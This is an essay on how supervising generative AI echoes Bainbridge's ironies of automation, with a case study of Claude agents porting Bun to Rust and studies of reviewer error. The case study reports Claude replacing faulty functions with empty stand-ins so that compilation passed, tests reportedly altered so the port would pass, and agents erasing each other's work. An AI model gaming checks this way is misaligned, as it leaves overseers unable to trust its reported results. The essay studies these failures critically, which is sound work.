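Bainbridge's operator has to be unusually skilled when he takes over because he must act immediately. Most office workers can look things up, ask a colleague or do a practice run first.

By his own account, deskilling has mostly made Friedrichsen slower. He seldom has time to write code now, and when he does, he has to look up many things he once knew by heart. He says his general experience still helps a great deal, but a task takes him much longer than when he programmed every day.

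Lapsed experts usually relearn a skill quickly, so an accountant whose software fails on Monday could spend Monday afternoon practising.

An office also doesn't need everyone to be able to do the work by hand. In a control room, the person on shift has to take over, but a law firm can pass a difficult draft to a partner in another city. A few practised people could cover for many colleagues, as long as those colleagues don't all need help at once.

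However, a pause helps the lapsed expert far more than the person who never learned. An out-of-practice lawyer might recover most of her speed in two weeks, but a new lawyer can't be trained in that time. Being able to pause therefore addresses the worry that experts will lose their skills better than it addresses the prediction that the next generation will never acquire them. A two-week pause becomes less useful as the people who once did the work retire.

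### When there is time but not enough people

Employers often automate to produce the same amount with fewer people. Suppose a legal department has to complete 100 contracts a week. A lawyer can draft five a week by hand, so the department used to need 20 lawyers. With AI, each lawyer can approve 20 a week, and the department now employs five. If its AI service goes down, five lawyers drafting by hand at the old rate can complete only 25 contracts a week.

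| | Contracts completed per week | Backlog after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lawyers working by hand | 100 | 0 |
| Five lawyers with AI | 100 | 0 |
| Five lawyers without AI, all able to draft | 25 | 150 |
| Five lawyers without AI, two able to draft | 10 | 180 |

In this example, most of the lost output comes from having fewer staff. During an outage, having five lawyers instead of 20 reduces output by 75 contracts a week, and their missing skill reduces it by another 15, so the department would fall far behind even if its supervisors were perfectly trained.

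Skill can still determine whether the most important work gets done. If 20 of the 100 contracts are urgent, five lawyers who can all draft will finish them, but if only two can draft, they will finish only half. The department might also take months to recover. If the five lawyers can approve 110 contracts a week once the AI is back, they reduce the backlog by ten a week, so clearing it after a two-week outage takes another 15 to 18 weeks.

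A second AI supplier would be a cheaper precaution than 15 more lawyers. It protects against an outage at one company, but not if both services depend on the same data centre or if a court rules that lawyers may not use either. It also does little for a department whose staff can't tell when a draft is wrong.

Hospitals have a similar problem when their electronic records stop working. Staff can still examine patients, but they have to order tests, record doses and pass on results on paper or by telephone. This is a manual skill too, and someone who trained after the hospital gave up paper charts may have practised it only in a drill. Paper is also slower, so even if everyone on duty has the skill, there may be too few of them to treat all the patients as usual. Postponing routine appointments frees some staff, but an emergency department can postpone little of its work.

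A staff shortage is worse when many deadlines fall together. An accounting firm can deal with one late tax return by asking for an extension or working through the night. If the AI fails in the last week before the filing date, the firm has the same problem with every client, and it can't get extra staff from its competitors because they have the problem too.

### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows how far AI can outpace the people supervising it. Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, and programmers download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, in the programming language Zig, before AI could do such work. Anthropic, whose programming assistant Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025.

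Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate all of Bun into Rust. Bun had suffered from crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. At its fastest, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the final change added just over a million lines. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

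Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. Doing that much work in 11 days would take about 100 engineers, even if they could divide it perfectly. Sumner works for the company that sells Claude, so his estimate may be too high. But even if it is several times too high, the port would have been far beyond a small team in the same time.

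He couldn't have read all of the code either. At an assumed pace of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read a million lines. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate people can follow, even when that is technically inefficient.

Sumner relied on other checks instead. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change itself and were told to assume it was wrong. Bun also had an unusually thorough set of automatic tests, with more than 60,000 on one platform, and he merged the new version only after all of them passed on every platform. He sampled the reviews to see whether the reviewers were catching differences from the original code, and read a lot of the new code side by side with the original.

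When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that generated the code instead of correcting the code by hand. This was a sensible way to repair a million lines, but it requires a working AI, so it isn't a manual fallback.

The port had a good fallback of another kind. Until Sumner merged the new code, he could have rejected all of it and kept the Zig version, losing some money and a few weeks. Nobody needed to be able to redo the port by hand, since by his account the team would never have attempted it that way. But going back to Zig gets harder as the team adds features and fixes to the Rust version, because they would have to give those up or write them again.

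### What happened to the code

The automatic tests missed some faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19 that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. In one, Claude had written 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment marking the value as temporary. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. In another, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked in the developers' test builds but failed for users.

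Critics also complained that someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass them, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from around the time of the merge. Sumner writes that no tests were skipped or deleted, which could be true even if some were altered.

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code on 17 June. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

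The general release took much longer than the port. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists dates that Sumner announced and missed, beginning with 7 July. The stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. In *Bun 1.4* (2026), Sumner and four colleagues report that this version uses less memory than the previous one and has more than halved Claude Code's typical processor use. These are the team's own measurements, and they include the effects of other improvements made at the same time.

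Updates since then include *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) on 4 September, which fixed 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) on 10 October, which fixed 166. These totals don't measure the port's quality, because they include new faults, old faults and requests for missing features.

The port seems to have worked so far. The gloomier predictions from before the release look wrong, although faults in a program this size can go unnoticed for years. The 14 weeks show that writing the code was only part of the job, but the team was also adding features during that time, so not all of it went to checking and repair.

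### Software that its owners do not understand

A company whose programmers don't understand its software has lost its manual fallback, even if all of them can program. Before they could fix a failed service, they would have to work out what the code does, and they may not have time.

The port is a poor example of this danger. Sumner had Claude follow the original almost line by line, and argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code. This is plausible because the design stayed the same and the team already knew it. Code written by people isn't always clear either. Piirainen quotes Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, as saying that Bun's code was already full of "hacks on top of hacks" before AI was involved, though Kelley may not be impartial about a project that abandoned his language.

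The changes the AI has written since then are more worrying. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted the changes proposed by Bun's automated account that were still awaiting a decision. They rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, or about 67 a day. At ten minutes per change, a person would need 11 hours a day just to keep the queue from growing.

By mid-August, more than 5,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from all contributors were open, according to Piirainen. In the previous month, the automated account had made 15,800 commits, or saved changes, compared with Sumner's 790. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude". Six months earlier, most pull requests had come from people prompting Claude.

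These counts don't measure understanding. Many of the open proposals may be duplicates or abandoned experiments, and a commit can be a single corrected word. People could still understand the parts that matter most. But if the program keeps changing faster than anyone can read the changes, their knowledge of it will go out of date, much as a plant operator's knowledge of the plant does.

Bun also still has Sumner, who built the original by hand and could recognise when a translation had gone wrong. In Bainbridge's terms, he belongs to the first generation of supervisors. The port's success is good evidence of what AI can do under someone like him, but little evidence of how a port would go under an engineer who had joined Bun in 2026 and had only ever approved Claude's changes. The port was also easier to supervise than most new software, because there was an original to compare it with and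 a large existing set of tests.

### Do long-running agents make an office more like a plant?

Unlike a chatbot, which produces an answer and stops, an AI agent can work for hours or days, taking thousands of steps without a person approving each one. Its supervisor, like a plant operator, has to keep up with something that changes while he thinks. During the Bun port, commits arrived at all hours, with 695 in the busiest hour.

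The agents could also go wrong quickly. About two minutes into the main translation run, several copies of Claude began using commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, and the run resumed. An operator can rarely stop a chemical plant with so little disruption. Programmers also keep a history of every saved change, so they can return the code to an earlier state, which steelmakers can't do with a spoiled batch.

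Another failure was harder to see. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, which means passing Rust's automatic error checks, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. This removed the errors, but the stand-ins didn't do what the functions were supposed to do. Bainbridge held that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Pausing an agent gives the supervisor time, but the supervisor may have a lot to catch up on. Someone taking over the port halfway through would have had to make sense of thousands of commits. The work could have stayed paused in the meantime, though a customer might not have been willing to wait.

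An office becomes much more like an industrial plant when its agents act on the outside world. Restoring an earlier version of a file does not recall an email, reverse a payment or make up a patient's missed dose. If an agent answers 500 customers an hour and starts promising each one a refund that the company doesn't owe, it will make 250 more promises in the half hour a supervisor takes to understand the problem. For failures too fast for a person to follow, Bainbridge would advise building in an automatic stop, such as a limit on how much the agent can spend before someone approves more. A supervisor with no manual skill can set such a limit, but deciding which promises to honour takes someone who knows the business.

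## How does checking generative AI differ from monitoring a plant?

An employer can fall back on people only after someone notices that the automation has gone wrong. In a plant, the controller holds each temperature or pressure at a set point, a target value that engineers chose in advance, and an alarm sounds when the reading strays too far. The main difference for a lawyer checking a contract drafted by AI is that she has no set point, because many different contracts would serve the client, and no alarm when a clause is missing. She usually has more time than a plant operator, but she has to decide for herself what to check the contract against.

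### What can a reviewer compare the output with?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They point out that older AI systems mostly produced a single prediction or risk score, whereas generative AI produces long texts and programs, often for tasks with no single correct answer. Some kinds of work can be checked against a reference, but a person still has to judge part of the result in each case.

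| Output | Reference | What the reference can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Automatic tests | Faults in anything the tests don't cover |
| Formal mathematical proof | A proof checker, which verifies every step | Whether the theorem is the one the mathematician wanted |
| Summary of a report | The report | Whether the summary includes what this reader needs |
| Answer with citations | The cited works | Other works that contradict the answer |
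| Contract | Templates and the law | Whether the terms suit this client |

A reference helps only if someone uses it properly. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy and experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

Some organisations use a second AI system as the alarm. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed different things. For the seven that none of them caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which matter because, as Bainbridge warned, a mass of flashing red lights confuses an operator.

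It is unclear whether people can catch the omissions that AI reviewers miss. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions are especially hard for clinicians to spot because they have to recognise what is absent. But according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions in AI-drafted patient messages about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

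### Errors that do not show

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because people can deal with a breakdown they can see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how much the obviousness of a failure matters when people check AI-written code. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

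Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution as four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. That difference probably exaggerates the value of careful checking, since the longer time includes repairing the code.

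Large errors are easier to notice than small ones, but people still miss many large errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

Fluent language may make errors harder to see. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley added five ironies to Bainbridge's. One is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the less able people are to tell how far to trust it. People usually judge information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information, and a fluent answer can hide all three. The effect is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found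 no study that had directly tested whether fluent text increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion despite evidence against it.

Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously therefore still holds, but generative AI often makes errors that are hard to notice. A program it writes may run without crashing but charge a few customers the wrong amount, and a legal argument it drafts may leave out the one case that defeats it.

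### Attention when faults are rare

The half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display does not directly apply to someone reviewing contracts, because they read a different text each time and can take a break without missing anything. It applies better to someone who watches an agent work for hours, waiting for it to do something wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another cause of carelessness among reviewers, "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop paying attention to what they are approving. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses how much AI output people can safely handle, notes that inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare faults.

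Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But those 11 cases came from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. Across the whole experiment, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

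Endsley doubts that people can compensate by checking more carefully whenever they sense that they have lost track. Another of her ironies is that more capable AI makes people worse at compensating. In her analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own awareness of a situation were only very weakly related to how much they knew. The confident programmers who handed in defective code fit this pattern.

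### Can reviewers keep up?

Bainbridge argued that a computer that people supervise closely should make decisions at a rate they can follow. A plant keeps running when its operator falls behind, whereas AI-written code can wait in a queue for review. The company then has to accept the delay, hire more reviewers or check less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

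| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | about 2 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

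The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

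These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had begun merging obviously broken code, its developers would have undone much more of it. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality when review has become easier to pass, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody found and chose to fix by undoing the change. Suppose 1,000 changes used to contain 40 faults, and developers noticed half of them and reverted 20 changes. If 1,000 changes now contain 80 faults and developers notice only a quarter of them, they still revert 20.

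A flat revert rate also doesn't measure what reviewers have stopped learning. Developers read each other's code partly to find out how the program works, and a company could lose that knowledge for years without reverting any more changes. The rate could also have stayed flat because much of the old reviewing caught few serious faults, in which case the company lost little by doing less of it.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. Reviewers were therefore commenting less even on code written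 without AI, unless much of the AI use went undetected.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found the opposite trend. The share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human pull requests. Among projects that skipped some reviews, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed far more often than their bug fixes, which suggests that the projects were choosing what to review. Neither result shows how carefully people read, since a review can consist of one click.

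Bainbridge also wanted the computer to use methods the operator could follow, so that an operator who disagreed with a decision could trace how the computer had reached it. Generative AI does not meet this requirement. Endsley argues that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand it. Such a system has learned from data, so it has no explicit rules to inspect, and what a user has learned about it may stop being true when it changes. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

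Knowing how the output was produced matters less when checking an AI's finished work than when monitoring a plant. An editor can judge a paragraph without knowing how the writer came up with it. Someone supervising an agent halfway through a job is closer to Bainbridge's operator, because they may need to know why the agent is deleting a file before they can decide whether to stop it.

### The "impossible task"

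Bainbridge thought that if a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, an operator could not judge the computer's decisions. This problem doesn't arise when employers use generative AI because it is faster or cheaper than their staff, as many do, rather than because it has better judgement. Endsley assumed in 2023 that people would still have to make up for AI's weaknesses, and her first irony is that AI "is still not that intelligent". Of her five ironies, this one has aged worst. She described ChatGPT as only rephrasing the information in its database, which is hard to reconcile with a system that could port half a million lines of Bun.

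As AI improves, more reviewers will judge work that is better than their own. Some can still do it well, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly work out which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Tests and proof checkers similarly make code and proofs easier to check. There is no such easy check for a recommendation to close a factory, and a manager who is worse than the AI at weighing the evidence cannot reliably tell when the AI has weighed it badly. She may still have information the AI lacks, such as what the owners promised the staff last year.

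The reviewer's task is impossible only when the AI has better judgement than she does, she has no independent way to check its result, and she knows nothing relevant that it lacks. Even when the task is possible, seeing the AI's answer first may make her do it less well. Endsley warns that people anchor on a recommendation and then look for evidence that confirms it. Since users often can't see an AI system's biases and limits, they may not realise when to distrust it.

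### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Bainbridge mentioned a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) found similar problems among people using AI. They drew on older automation research and recent user studies to explain why AI sometimes makes people less productive.

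Some researchers argue that generative AI moves people from producing work to evaluating it, and that evaluation is harder when someone else wrote the material. Vaithilingam and colleagues compared programmers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with programmers using ordinary autocomplete. The Copilot users more often failed to finish their tasks, and those who finished were no faster. Some said they couldn't rely on intuition to guess where a bug might be because they hadn't written the code.

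AI can also rearrange work in unhelpful ways. Users have to write prompts and adapt the output, and they may no longer be able to work in their usual order. In one study, manufacturing designers who used to work out a design step by step had to specify its parameters in advance. In another, advertising copywriters produced worse work when AI wrote most of the text than when it only commented on theirs.

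Generative AI can also interrupt its users. Programmers who already knew what they wanted to write stopped to read Copilot's long suggestions, and some switched the suggestions off. Earlier experiments had found that long, complex interruptions make it much harder to resume a task.

Automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Autopilots reduced pilots' workload in straight flight but added to it before landing, when pilots had to reprogram the system on top of their other work. Copilot helped with short, repetitive code, but users first had to break a problem into small pieces, which was the difficult part. Choi and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 helped with simple legal analysis but did poorly on complex reasoning.

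Much of this evidence comes from small studies of early coding assistants, and some of it is out of date. Agents can now break down a large programming job themselves, and they don't interrupt a programmer mid-sentence, though they may stop to ask for permission. The developers in He and colleagues' study were also completing far more changes than before. But the work has shifted even further from producing code to evaluating it. At the company in that study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, even after the researchers adjusted for size.

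### What happens as errors become rarer?

Generative AI still makes many mistakes in some jobs, and these errors may keep reviewers in practice, as frequent alarms did for the plant operators Bainbridge described. If so, reviewers might lose that practice as the systems improve.

| | Unreliable system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 200 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 60% |
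| Errors caught | 180 | 6 |
| Errors that slip through | 20 | 4 |

The reviewer has become worse at catching errors, yet only a fifth as many reach the customer. Even if she caught none, only ten would reach the customer, half as many as before. But she now gets almost no practice at catching errors. If she checks 20 outputs a day, she used to see four errors a day and now sees one a week. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely people are to notice a problem and be able to take over.

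Her catch rate can fall even if her skill and concentration stay the same. Suppose she catches every obvious error and half of the subtle ones. If the unreliable system made 160 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, she caught 180 of the 200. If the improved system makes two obvious errors and eight subtle ones, she catches six of the ten. An employer who saw only the two catch rates could not tell whether she had lost skill.

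The improvement in safety also depends on how much work the system does. With five times as many outputs, the improved system would again let through 20 errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a similar example in which AI triples the number of applications to a government agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Even at the original volume, the four remaining errors could be more serious than the original 20.

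Some evidence suggests that today's errors keep people busy. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, including 141 who were using AI to write up their consultations. Of those 141, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documents, and 41% corrected nearly all of them. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can catch many errors when errors are common.

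However, frequent errors don't necessarily give reviewers practice in doing the work. Bainbridge's operators responded to an alarm by controlling the process themselves, and they saw what happened next. A doctor who rewrites a faulty note gets some practice in writing notes, but a programmer who tells an agent to fix its own bug mainly practises spotting bugs. Reviewers also learn little from errors they never discover. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from growing familiarity with the tasks. Frequent errors therefore probably help people stay good at reviewing, if they find out what they missed, but do less to maintain their manual skill.

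The claim that this practice will end is fairly convincing for any fixed task, and employers would have good reason to let it end. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking every brief then saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, since 27 is 4.5% of 600 minutes. A 27-minute check saves an average of two hours per brief at an error rate of 20%, but only six minutes at 1%. The paper tested its theory only on an AI reviewer, but the arithmetic applies to people as well. The pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises as the AI becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow*.

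But the tasks given to AI rarely stay the same. A law firm whose AI stops making mistakes in simple leases may start giving it harder work, such as mergers, and the error rate could climb back to 20%. Those errors would keep the firm's reviewers in practice only if they knew enough about mergers to recognise them. A junior lawyer might have learned on the simple leases, but those would no longer need much correction.

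## Can people judge work they have never done themselves?

A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted leases may never have drafted one. If reviewing them well requires knowing how to draft them, the generational prediction affects her everyday job. Otherwise, it matters only on the rare occasions when somebody has to do the work by hand. Inexperienced people are clearly worse at rejecting wrong advice from an AI system, but it is much less clear how much of this comes from a lack of manual practice.

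### Why judging might depend on doing

A reviewer usually notices a fault because something differs from what she expected. Expectations matter most for omissions, because nothing on the page shows that a clause is missing. A lawyer who has drafted 50 leases has had to decide 50 times who pays when the roof leaks, so she looks for a clause that covers it. Someone who has only read 50 finished leases has seen that clause just as often, but may never have had to think about why it is there.

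People who produce work can also experiment. Kessel and Wickens compared students who controlled a cursor with students who watched an autopilot do it. Before making the comparison, they noted that a controller can test a hunch about the system by making a move and watching the response. A programmer does much the same when he changes one line to see what breaks. A reviewer mostly sees the choices the author made and seldom learns what the alternatives would have done.

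In some jobs, checking an answer means working it out again. A radiologist can't verify an AI system's reading of a scan without reading the scan herself, so judging the work takes nearly the same skill as doing it. A programmer can also run the code to see whether it works.

### The same wrong advice for novices and experts

Several researchers have given wrong AI advice to people with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

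In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
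| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of mammogram readers did about equally well. A hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told its experts from its beginners. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those cases wrong. The AI's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which is unusually bad, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

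In the aneurysm experiment, the AI's false findings did not change how many scans the very experienced readers rated unremarkable. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated just as many of these scans unremarkable, so by this measure they could do the manual task as well as the experts. But they gave way when the AI disagreed with them. They may have lacked confidence rather than skill. Each of these results comes from only 30 ratings, apparently by three people.

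*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern with pictures of eardrums. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still benefited from correct ones.

In a much larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues showed nearly 800 participants pictures of skin conditions with an AI diagnosis and, sometimes, a plain-language explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that these explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the laypeople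 only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing possible diseases. The two groups' results are therefore not directly comparable. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did.

Xu's explanation of the difference fits the case for dependence. An experienced doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a novice may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. Even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before making up their own minds, which supports his account. If a reviewer's protection comes from forming an independent answer, someone who cannot form one has no such protection.

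### Students who were probably guessing

The most dramatic recent results come from medical students who had finished their basic courses but had not started their main hospital training. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 of these students to three groups of 37 and gave them all 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group received correct AI-generated explanations, another received plausible but misleading ones, and the third received none.

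| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

These figures come from Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial. Students who read an explanation were more confident, whether or not the explanation was correct. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not use their confidence to tell which answers were wrong.

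But the students without explanations were apparently guessing. They chose the right answer 21% of the time and the wrong answer that the misleading explanations supported about 20% of the time (25% of the 79% they got wrong). Random guessing would produce almost the same numbers if each question had five options. The trial therefore shows how easily a persuasive text can steer people who don't know the answer, and is little evidence about reviewers who know the subject but have never practised it.

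It is also odd that the correct explanations did not help. Students with misleading explanations chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time. If students simply trusted the AI's explanations, those with correct ones should have chosen the right answer about as often, but they did so only 23% of the time. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. Until someone explains this difference, the trial is weak evidence for Teng and colleagues' broader conclusion that bad AI explanations harm novices more than good ones help them.

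*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the students in the trial also worked alone in an artificial test. It contrasts the trial with a survey by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior students who used AI on real cases under experienced doctors. Those who used AI more went on to report better critical thinking, but nobody tested whether they caught more errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a small test of younger students, found that AI helped most where students' own diagnoses were weakest, but that students did not seem to reliably tell helpful advice from harmful.

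### Knowledge, years and practice

An inexperienced radiologist has read fewer scans by hand than a very experienced one, but she also knows less about rare conditions and has had fewer chances to find out later whether she was right. She may be less willing to contradict a system that her hospital bought. Some of the weakest people in her year will also leave the profession before anyone can test them as experts.

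These experiments can't isolate the effect of manual practice, because even the least experienced radiologists had presumably read some scans by hand.

Xu and colleagues came somewhat closer by also testing people without AI. Zewe reports that the participants who did worst on their own deferred to the AI most. This links the ability to do the task with the ability to judge someone else's answer. But people who know more about skin disease will do better at both, whether they learned it from practice or from books.

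A researcher who wanted to separate these influences would look for someone who has spent years in a field and knows a lot about it but has never practiced it. The sociologist Harry Collins comes close.

### Learning to judge by talking

Since 1972, Collins has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He could not do their calculations, build their equipment or contribute to their papers, but he found that he could discuss the physics with them and follow their disputes.

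Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability interactional expertise, which a person acquires by talking at length with people who do the work. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work oneself. The boldest version of their idea, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that a person who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become so fluent that no one could distinguish them from a practitioner by a test using language alone. They claim that the understanding a person gains this way can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, but they don't claim that anyone can learn to ride a bicycle by talking about it.

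If they are right, a reviewer doesn't need to have produced the work. She needs long contact with people who do.

Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, who directed the American detector project LIGO, shows what such a reviewer might achieve. They disagreed about whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build 4-kilometre detectors. Barish said the prototype was already quiet enough and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the laser light that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he expected only routine engineering problems.

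Collins had found a real gap in an expert's reasoning, with help from the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but that did not show how much the gap mattered. The noise did not stop LIGO from detecting gravitational waves in 2015, after upgrades. Collins later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now describe that attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

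### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with imitation games. A judge from a particular group questions two hidden people, a member of the group and a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Their first games involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, pretenders who had spent long enough among a group's members talked just like them, while judges could identify pretenders who had not.

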